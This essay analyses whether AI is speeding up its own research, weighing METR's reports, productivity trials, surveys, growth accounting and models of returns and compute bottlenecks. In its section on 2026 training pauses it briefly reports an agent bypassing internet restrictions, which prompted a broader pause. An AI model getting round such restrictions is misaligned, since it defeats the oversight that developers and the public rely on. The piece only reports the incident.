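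In mathematics, the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that papers contained no more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. But the lists of famous problems contain a few striking AI results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI also announced its Navier–Stokes proof only after METR's note.

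The record on algorithms is the most relevant evidence here because making AI more efficient is an optimisation problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. AI also cut the record time for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset by about 23 percent, from 2.59 seconds, but cuts of that size are not unusual in the contest's history. Progress on some problems has become hard. In matrix multiplication, six improvements since 2010 have lowered the best proven exponent by only 0.0024, and people proved all six.

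METR is puzzled that progress in algorithms has not accelerated, because AI systems have set new records on individual optimisation problems at trivial cost. It suggests that some fields may receive more money, suit AI better or have better records. Laboratories may also hide their discoveries. Anthropic has limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for this work than Anthropic's staff. The flat series are evidence against a general surge in algorithm design, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside a laboratory. Gurobi's next annual release is one simple thing to watch.

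### Models close to the trend

Another sceptical argument is that the models that made headlines in 2026 were about as good as the existing trend predicted. This was a reasonable reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index for most of the year. Starting from GPT-5's score and adding 14 points a year gives about 165 for early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

That trend already included the acceleration that came with reasoning models, so a model on the line was improving at the faster pace that began in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found this acceleration in three of its four measures. Models could also stay on the line while AI contributed more to progress. Naam himself notes that, by Anthropic's account, more powerful AI has been key to keeping up the current pace. If so, AI was offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the curve would look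 the same as if neither had changed.

By November, the argument was somewhat weaker. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend, and METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace includes Anthropic's unreleased models. A sceptic can still say that one company's scores rose fastest on tasks that computers can grade.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more basic objection to such curves. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care with which METR built its tasks in 2025 but criticised its use of human working time to measure their difficulty. A model may easily do a task that takes a person a day yet fail at one that takes a minute. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon of several hours as general competence, but less of a reason to ignore a change of slope, since METR measured earlier models in the same way.

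### Who has changed their mind

METR's November report contradicts one of Naam's premises, that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration. OpenAI's update weakens another, that agents had made little progress on real research tasks. Neither addresses his central claim about diminishing returns. Noahpinion's summary of the debate, written after METR's report, lists Naam's original arguments and mentions no revision. It also cites support from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain has taken more resources. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

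Naam says he could be wrong and wants to recalibrate as data arrive. His estimate of the feedback loop could be tested by checking how much useful research grew as researchers used more AI. By his figures, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices, rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. His estimate would be far too low if useful research rose almost in proportion to tokens, and too high if experiments barely increased.

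Ryan Greenblatt forecast a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026. thezvi lists this among the forecasts that METR's report has made out of date, but gives no new estimate from Greenblatt. The old forecast is less clearly wrong than it looks. A true figure of 1.3 would not have surprised METR. METR's ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and if AI caused 80 percent of that gain, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.3-fold.

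Others have changed their views more. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a later post by the same blogger, Zvi, covers shorter forecasts from Patel and from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and wants a pause. These changes were all largely responses to one report, so they don't independently confirm it. Zvi thinks shorter forecasts are right but that some people are overreacting, and asks why anyone needed to hear from METR before believing what the companies had been saying for months.

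### What the "self" refers to

The critic Eryk Salvaggio raises an objection that would apply even to a stronger loop. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He draws on a technical paper that treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. When a model trains on programming problems, for example, the signal is whether its code passes the tests. Somebody has to choose that signal and replace it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio argues that current models can't produce equally good signals for every part of their own development.

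This explains why he is unimpressed by progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He accepts that the gains are real, but denies that they show progress in the other abilities self-improvement would need. Copies of one model also share the same training, so without fresh input they may converge on the same ideas. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Although he doesn't mention it, the howl happens because the sound gains strength on every pass, so the comparison also illustrates how a loop can amplify itself without producing anything useful.

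His main evidence is an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Researchers took the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. When their own automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they spent less than half of their budget for AI use. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents failed at choosing hypotheses and knowing when to start again, which is where Salvaggio thinks people remain necessary.

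Salvaggio's critique is strongest against the strict meaning of recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor alone. In today's companies, people choose the goals and tests, and investors and customers pay for the chips. The fixed-input test, however, is whether progress would still accelerate if a constant number of people kept supplying judgment, so it doesn't require a machine with a "self". Researchers can therefore investigate Salvaggio's objection by checking whether each new round of progress needs more human judgment than the last. If it does, a constant staff will eventually hold progress back. Agents that could repeatedly choose good research questions, notice failed approaches and devise new tests would be strong evidence against his view.

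Salvaggio also distrusts the circumstances in which these claims appear. METR's report came out, with its most useful evidence redacted, when Anthropic was about to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes METR as independent but closely tied to the industry it monitors. A commercial motive is a good reason to demand evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the finding false. The same caution applies to sceptics, since Naam's calculation uses figures that OpenAI chose to publish.

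Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, has a different reason for doubting that the question deserves so much attention. He thinks steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields anyway, and that an explosion might be hard to distinguish from the progress already under way. He argues that if an explosion is possible, slowing AI development by half would only postpone it by a few years. Yet he also says a slowdown might let safety research catch up if progress is steady, but not if it accelerates without limit, so by his own account the value of slowing down depends on which kind of growth is happening.

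## Separating AI's contribution from computing power, staff and money

Much of the disagreement among these views is about what causes AI progress to speed up. AI's help with research may be responsible, but so may extra chips, staff or data. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration depends on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. The cause also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that a doubled pace counts towards one of the policy's thresholds only if AI's work on research could plausibly have caused it, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

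The effects of these inputs are hard to separate because companies increase them all at once. A laboratory that raises new money spends it on chips, researchers, training data and AI agents in the same months. Staff and chips have both roughly tripled each year, so we can't tell from the historical record how much each contributed.

New methods also tend to arrive together. Reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning came within the same few months of 2024, and Epoch AI notes that laboratories were also giving models more computing power to answer questions. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there was steady. Comparing benchmarks may show which training methods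 helped, but not whether people or AI developed them.

### Growth accounting

Economists face a similar problem when they explain why national economies grow. They estimate how much growth extra workers and machines would have produced, subtract it from the total and attribute the remainder, called the Solow residual, to better technology. We can do the same for AI progress by subtracting what extra computing power, staff and money would have produced.

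Suppose a hypothetical company's best model improves by 24 ECI points in a year. As in the earlier calculations, each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points. The return to research is 1; staff make up a third of research effort and experimental chips two-thirds.

| Source of progress | Invented growth over the year | ECI points explained |
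|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold | 9.0 |
| Experimental compute | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| Staff | 2-fold | 1.5 |
| Remainder | | 8.7 |
| Total | | 24 |

The remainder may include uncounted chips as well as AI's contribution. If the company's chips had really grown 1.5 times as much as the accountant thought, training compute would have risen sixfold and experimental compute 4.5-fold. Compute would then explain another 4.4 points, about half the original remainder, leaving 4.3.

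An outsider could easily make an error of that size. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year for all AI chips and four- to fivefold a year for training compute, so using the first figure in place of the second could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. METR avoided this error by using Anthropic's own records, so it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute.

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the gain in capability that training compute doesn't explain, rather than observing it directly. AI's contribution is then whatever is left of that gain after subtracting the effects of staff and experiments. This remainder includes the errors from both steps, so it would not be a measurement of AI's help even if the figures for chips were perfect.

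Spending on data is probably the largest missing input. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of it, though they suggest that the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI could provide partial ones. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If the invented company had gained 3 points by buying better training problems from a contractor, the accountant would have credited AI with those points too, which would have been right only if AI agents had written the problems.

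The result also depends on the assumed return to research. With a return of 1.5 instead of 1, staff and chips used for experiments explain 9.4 points instead of 6.3, and the remainder falls from 8.7 to 5.6. Growth accounting is therefore better at ruling out other causes than at proving AI is the cause. If generous estimates for every other input still left a large remainder, and that remainder grew as AI use grew, AI would be the most likely explanation.

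### Trials with and without AI

A more direct method is to compare people's work with and without AI. In a randomised trial, chance decides when people may use it, so hiring or new chips should affect both sides equally. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an influential trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the toss, splitting up the work or writing longer code couldn't make AI look productive.

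The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40 percent.

The slowdown result is now dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also working on mature projects that they knew well and that had high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't mean AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help. The gap between developers' beliefs and the measured result is more relevant today, because most later evidence about AI's effect on productivity comes from asking people.

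METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both estimates were too uncertain to exclude a small slowdown. By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the data were unreliable. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

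A trial can miss a large effect of AI if developers leave some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, but if the developer leaves out the last task, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also had trouble measuring time, because people worked on other things while their agents ran.

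METR has considered several ways to fix the design. It could set the tasks itself, pay more for a short and intensive trial, or have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or none. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join. As AI improves, developers give up more by working without it, so these trials become harder to run as their results become more important.

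### What people report about themselves

Surveys are much cheaper, but participants have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. The METR survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, found a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in value. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, although METR's trial from that spring had found a slowdown.

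The gap between speed and value probably comes from task substitution. When AI makes a task quick, people do it even if it isn't worth much. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but would never have built it without AI. Tom Cunningham of METR calls these "Cadillac tasks".

The average also depends on who responded. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and the respondents who used AI most reported the largest gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

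Staff at Anthropic have reported much larger gains. An earlier survey by the company found a 50 percent boost in productivity. About 130 employees answered the poll behind the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The twelvefold figure from the autumn is the average reported by users of the company's most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express. It is double the gain reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

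| Evidence | Period | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial by Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR's second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| METR's survey of technical workers | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
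| Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 4 times the output |
| Informal polls and interviews at Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times the productivity |

These results don't form a trend, because the people, tasks and questions all differ. Selection also affects them differently. Enthusiasts avoided METR's second trial, which probably lowered its estimate, while a poll about the newest model covers people who have chosen to use it, which can raise the estimate. Still, Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice than the developers in the trials, so they have probably gained more.

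The 2025 trial suggests a correction for self-reports, but nobody knows whether it holds for large gains. Developers in the trial were judging small effects from unfamiliar tools. They believed they were working 1.25 times as fast when their real speed was 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If people exaggerate large gains by the same proportion, the fourfold figure falls to about 2.7 and the twelvefold figure to about 8.

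Code output provides a partial check. Thomas Kwa estimated for METR that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code means about 2.8 times as much research output per person. That estimate hardly depends on whether extra code can easily replace other research work. If it can't, researchers spend the time they save on other work, but if it can, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup per hour of coding is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

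The quality of the extra code makes a larger difference. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa adjusts for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of about twofold. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the model. METR has found that project maintainers would reject about half of AI agents' code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automated tests.

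### What a fourfold gain would do for the company

Even if Anthropic's staff really did produce four times as much, the company's overall pace of progress may not have doubled. In the system card that reported this figure, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling that pace, and estimated that doing so through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about fortyfold. Kwa thinks a 3.5-fold gain might be enough, and Cotra estimates about tenfold.

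Most of this disagreement is about how much weight to give labour in research. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed rises with the 0.55 power of labour and the 0.45 power of compute. Salaries' share of spending suggests a weight closer to one-third for labour. Kwa also assumes that progress speeds up as much as research does, whereas Cotra accounts for the part of progress that comes directly from larger training runs. The table follows one of Cotra's cases in assuming that larger runs supplied half of the earlier pace of progress. It doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

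| Weight of labour in research | Research speed after a fourfold gain | Overall pace | Gain in staff output needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 27-fold |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 9-fold |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 7-fold |

Anthropic's fortyfold figure implies a weight of about 0.3, close to the spending share. The figure follows from a reasonable view of how much research depends on chips, even though it looks extreme. With any of these weights, a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace, so the staff poll and Anthropic's statement about overall progress can both be right.

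The table may still overstate AI's contribution. It assumes that labour keeps the same weight however much of it there is. If experiments are the bottleneck, each further gain in staff output will add less to progress, so going from 4 to 12 times will help less than the formula implies. Individual gains can also fail to raise the company's overall output, as when agents write code faster than people can review it.

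Even a large contribution from AI could be smaller than that of new chips. In one of Kwa's examples, research compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 5.1 times as fast, with chips accounting for a factor of 2.5 and AI for a factor of 2.

### Experiments that change the inputs

An experiment could measure these weights directly by varying labour and compute separately. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments in a 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, cite it when discussing the possibility that a shortage of experimental compute will hold research back. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu had already tried to learn from past changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were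 inconclusive.

The simplest version of the random allocation that Cunningham and colleagues propose has four groups. One keeps its usual resources, one gets twice the AI labour, one gets twice the chips, and one gets both. The following invented results show each group's research output relative to the first group's.

| | Usual chips | Twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usual AI labour | 1.0 | 1.3 |
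| Twice the AI labour | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Doubling AI labour adds 10 percent to output if the number of chips stays the same, but 46 percent if the number of chips has already doubled. A company that doubled both could therefore credit AI with either figure, depending on which increase it counted first. When two inputs depend on each other this strongly, no single percentage is AI's true share. The 10 percent figure is the relevant one for the fixed-input test because it measures the effect of adding AI labour without adding chips.

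Asking research managers to guess the same four numbers would cost almost nothing. METR also recommends surveying managers about productivity, because they are closer to decisions about spending on AI and may give less biased answers than people judging themselves. But managers compete for chips and staff, so they have a reason to exaggerate what more of either would achieve. Randomly allocating resources to even a few teams would show how far to trust the managers' guesses.

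A related trial could give some teams a better model and keep the others on an older one, with the same chips for everyone. It would measure the least certain term in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which is how research effort responds to capability. If the two models were one ECI point apart, the trial would need to detect a difference of about 15 percent in team output. If a team's output typically varies by about 50 percent for unrelated reasons, that would take roughly 170 teams in each group by the usual statistical standards.

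The trial would be much more practical with models five points apart. At the threshold for self-sustaining growth, the better model should raise output about 2.2-fold, which a trial with about seven teams in each group could detect. Distinguishing the threshold from the economists' estimate of 9 percent per point would take about 35 teams in each group. A large laboratory could perhaps manage that, although it would have to keep its best model from half of the teams for months.

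The trial would still need a good measure of research output. Counting experiments would reward teams for running trivial ones, while waiting for a finished model would take too long and mix the work of many teams. The trial could instead give every team the same small training problem and measure how much each team reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed score. That would test optimisation well but reveal little about how well teams choose new research directions. Teams would also have to avoid sharing discoveries with other groups during the trial, or the groups would become more alike.

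### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some training, though for safety reasons. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had announced a broader pause for its most capable models in September, covering other training, evaluation and any use with tools.

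The August pauses came closest to freezing a single input. If researchers and agents kept finding better algorithms while the large runs were on hold, the improvements should have accumulated, and the next model should have recovered some of the lost progress. If algorithmic progress stopped as well, that would suggest researchers depend on large runs to learn what works.

Two weeks is too short to show the difference in capability scores. At 14 ECI points a year, even a complete stop would reduce progress by only about half a point, which the error in a single model's score could easily hide. The stop was also far from complete. Anthropic finished training two of its internal models between August and October, according to The Indian Express, so its pause can't have stopped all of its large runs.

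The companies also changed other things at the same time. Chips freed from training one model could run experiments or train another, which would speed up algorithmic research, but researchers may also have moved to security work, which would slow it down. The timing was not random either, because the pauses followed security incidents involving unusually capable models.

September's broader pause is even harder to interpret because it restricted both training and the use of AI agents, and either restriction could have caused a slowdown in research. The restriction on agents may have been mild, since the median OpenAI researcher used about four times as much AI in October as in mid-August, measured at list prices.

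The companies could still use their internal records to compare weekly progress on small, fixed training problems before, during and after each pause, along with the chips, staff and agents assigned to each kind of work. Records would be especially useful from a team that lost access to the best agents but kept the same chips and staff. Neither company has published such a comparison.

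## Whether acceleration would continue if outside inputs stopped growing

Even if AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, it did so while the company was still buying chips and hiring people. If the buying and hiring stopped, progress might keep accelerating, settle at a steady rate or fade. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could limit the growth of computing, and they cite a report in The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no bottleneck within the next 12 months, but it was looking at a company that could still buy more chips.

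### How fast the returns to software research diminish

If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, the return to research would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), define this return as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With a return of x, each doubling takes 2^(1/x − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses their assumption that the first doubling takes a month.

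| Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3 doublings in the first year |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings in the first year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | Infinite after 3.4 months |
| 2.4 | 0.67 times | Infinite after 3 months |

Most estimates of the return come from one set of studies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how to fit Jones's equation to fields of software with long records of efficiency. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 from this work, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. That range runs from a loop that slows down from the start to one that reaches infinity in three months. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer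 chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

The data behind these figures are weak. For chess, it isn't clear whether to count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the smaller group grows much faster, so counting only that group makes the return look lower. The efficiency of Stockfish, a leading chess program, also jumped in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks, which others had invented. More fundamentally, Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that often no measure of research effort explains the record significantly better than an equation in which effort has no effect. Nobody doubts that research has some effect, but its size can't be estimated from such a record.

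Later estimates mostly reuse this evidence. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 1.25, the typical return in these software studies, as its default, while allowing for roughly tenfold uncertainty in one of the terms used to calculate it. Eth and Davidson also compare the median improvement across all kinds of algorithms, 28 percent a year, with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives a return of 4, which they treat with great caution. They argue that the published figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training, so their best guess for the return today is between 1 and 4. If hardware stopped growing, they would lower that range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the threshold.

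Returns must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that any given hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above human ability, since humans were only the first animals clever enough to do science. This is a fair argument that there is a lot of room for progress, but we can't infer from it how quickly returns will fall before software reaches the limit.

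### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

Eth and Davidson lower their estimate because the historical record comes entirely from years in which computing power was growing. In an invented example, efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a return of 1.6. But if the supply of chips for experiments also tripled, and chips make up two-thirds of research effort, the return to all effort was only 1.1. If the chip supply then stops growing while AI labour continues to grow, only a third of research effort is growing, so the effective return falls to about 0.4 and progress fades.

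Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. The same chips would then support more experiments as well as more AI labour, and the return in the example would stay at 1.1. The outcome therefore depends on whether experiments that use less compute are good enough.

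Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The next table shows research output when labour grows but the number of chips does not. Output starts at 1, and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
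|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 (strong substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Whenever σ is below one, adding AI labour can raise output only up to a limit. The formulas that Kwa and Cotra used to estimate AI's effect on Anthropic's pace assume σ is exactly one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only how AI thinking replaces human thinking, so its conditions for a lasting acceleration apply only if chips don't run short.

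Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. If companies shift heavily towards computing as it gets cheaper, the two inputs are probably substitutes. The estimate from their basic model suggests that they are. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero.

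The same history can produce both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a laboratory ends up with four times as much computing power per researcher. A twofold change in price has led to a fourfold change in the mix of inputs, so σ is 2. But if a full-scale experiment now needs four times as much computing power, each researcher can run only as many as before, and each one costs twice as much relative to wages. Measured in full-scale experiments, the price has doubled and the mix hasn't changed, so σ is 0. The answer depends on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their figures for wages and research computing are limited, so the estimate would be rough even if the choice of model were settled.

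Eth and Davidson expect researchers to learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as better prompts or better tools for finished models. Eth and Davidson concede that relying on these workarounds might slow progress. The GPT-4 example also offers only limited support, because OpenAI was predicting how one design would perform when enlarged. A researcher choosing between two designs has to know whether one's advantage over the other will change with size.

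### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

The advantage of the transformer, the most important design change in modern AI, grew with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. The study trained both with increasing amounts of computing power and measured how much each needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much at a higher standard, which takes larger training runs. The paper puts the gap at about 77 times at the scale of the largest runs of 2017, when the transformer was new.

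Other improvements seemed to give the same gain at every scale. Two examples are switching from a simpler method to Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model during training, and switching from an early transformer to a modern one.

Scale-dependent improvements make research look more productive than it is. For a company that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then bought more chips every year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing even if the company's researchers had discovered nothing else. The usual accounting method counts that growth as algorithmic progress, but the growth would stop when the company stopped buying chips.

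Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort triples each year, the return is 0.83 at the frontier and 0.37 at small scale. With the lower return, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 42 percent, in logarithmic terms, instead of 15. A laboratory that stopped growing today would still operate at a large scale, so its return could be higher than 0.37.

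Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling algorithmic quality alone leaves capability at 100, because the laboratory lacks the compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling compute alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400.

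Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers with fixed compute might find different algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The NanoGPT contest offers some support for this. Its target is a small model of fixed ability, yet the 700-fold gain since 2019 is about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as Gundlach's estimate for the frontier. But the contestants could borrow ideas from companies with far more chips, and there would be fewer such ideas if nobody's computing power were growing.

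### Spurts that look like lasting acceleration

Progress can come in spurts if AI can reduce only part of training costs. In this invented example, that part starts at 90 percent of the total, and AI gets better at reducing it every quarter.

| Month | Cost AI can't reduce | Cost AI can reduce | Total cost | Gain in overall efficiency over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | |
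| 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1.7 times |
| 15 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 1.2 times |

For nine months, each quarter brings a bigger gain than the last, and an observer could easily conclude that progress had become self-sustaining. The acceleration then ends, even though AI is cutting its own part of the cost faster than ever. The whole spurt can raise efficiency at most tenfold. At Cunningham and colleagues' conversion rate, that is about 15 ECI points, or roughly a year of progress at the industry's usual pace.

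The end of the acceleration can be seen coming in the breakdown of costs, but not in overall efficiency. The part of costs that AI can reduce falls from 75 percent of the total after six months to 50 percent after nine and 17 percent after twelve. This share measures how much AI's improvements still add to overall efficiency. A one percent efficiency gain in the part AI is improving raises overall efficiency by 0.75 percent after six months, but by only 0.17 percent after twelve.

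Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and least with new model designs, which take a lot of resources to test. If AI later becomes good at designing models too, progress could speed up again.

A burst of progress can also end within one kind of work. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, the agents' progress levelled off, while people kept finding gains at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each one percent of extra speed, based on interviews with contributors. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches. A better model may find further gains, so the levelling-off may apply only to the agents METR tested.

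### Acceleration confined to tasks that are easy to check

The loop can sustain itself even if AI improves at only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which matters to the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. It may also improve faster, because companies can train models directly on tasks that a computer can check.

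Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate without a matching acceleration in broad capability. Suppose the loop strength is 1.2, but each one percent gain in efficiency makes the next gain add 0.3 percent less to broad capability. The relevant sum for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Because this is below one, the growth of broad capability would slow even as algorithms improved at an accelerating rate. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might lead to solutions to old puzzles in mathematics and new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remained slow.

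Some measures of capability could become infinite without AI becoming generally intelligent. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite once a system's success rate reaches 100 percent. Similarly, an infinite value for METR's time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

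Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to progress on broad ones. An AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a method of learning from very few examples, or of continuing to learn while in use. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such a discovery could quickly turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one. METR's tests in the autumn, in which models did worse on work that called for judgment, fit the narrow account. But those tests measured ability at a single point in time, so they don't show how fast each kind of ability is improving, which is the question in dispute.

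### The time each trip round the loop takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions both hold. The generation times, meaning how long each trip round the loop takes, must add up to a finite total over infinitely many trips, and the gains from those trips must add up without limit.

| Length of successive trips | Total time for infinitely many trips | Can capability reach infinity by a fixed date? |
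|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 3, 3, 3 … | Infinite | No, however large each gain |
| 12 months, 6, 4, 3 … | Infinite | No, however large each gain |
| 6 months, 3, 1.5, 0.75 … | 12 months | Yes, even if every gain is the same size |

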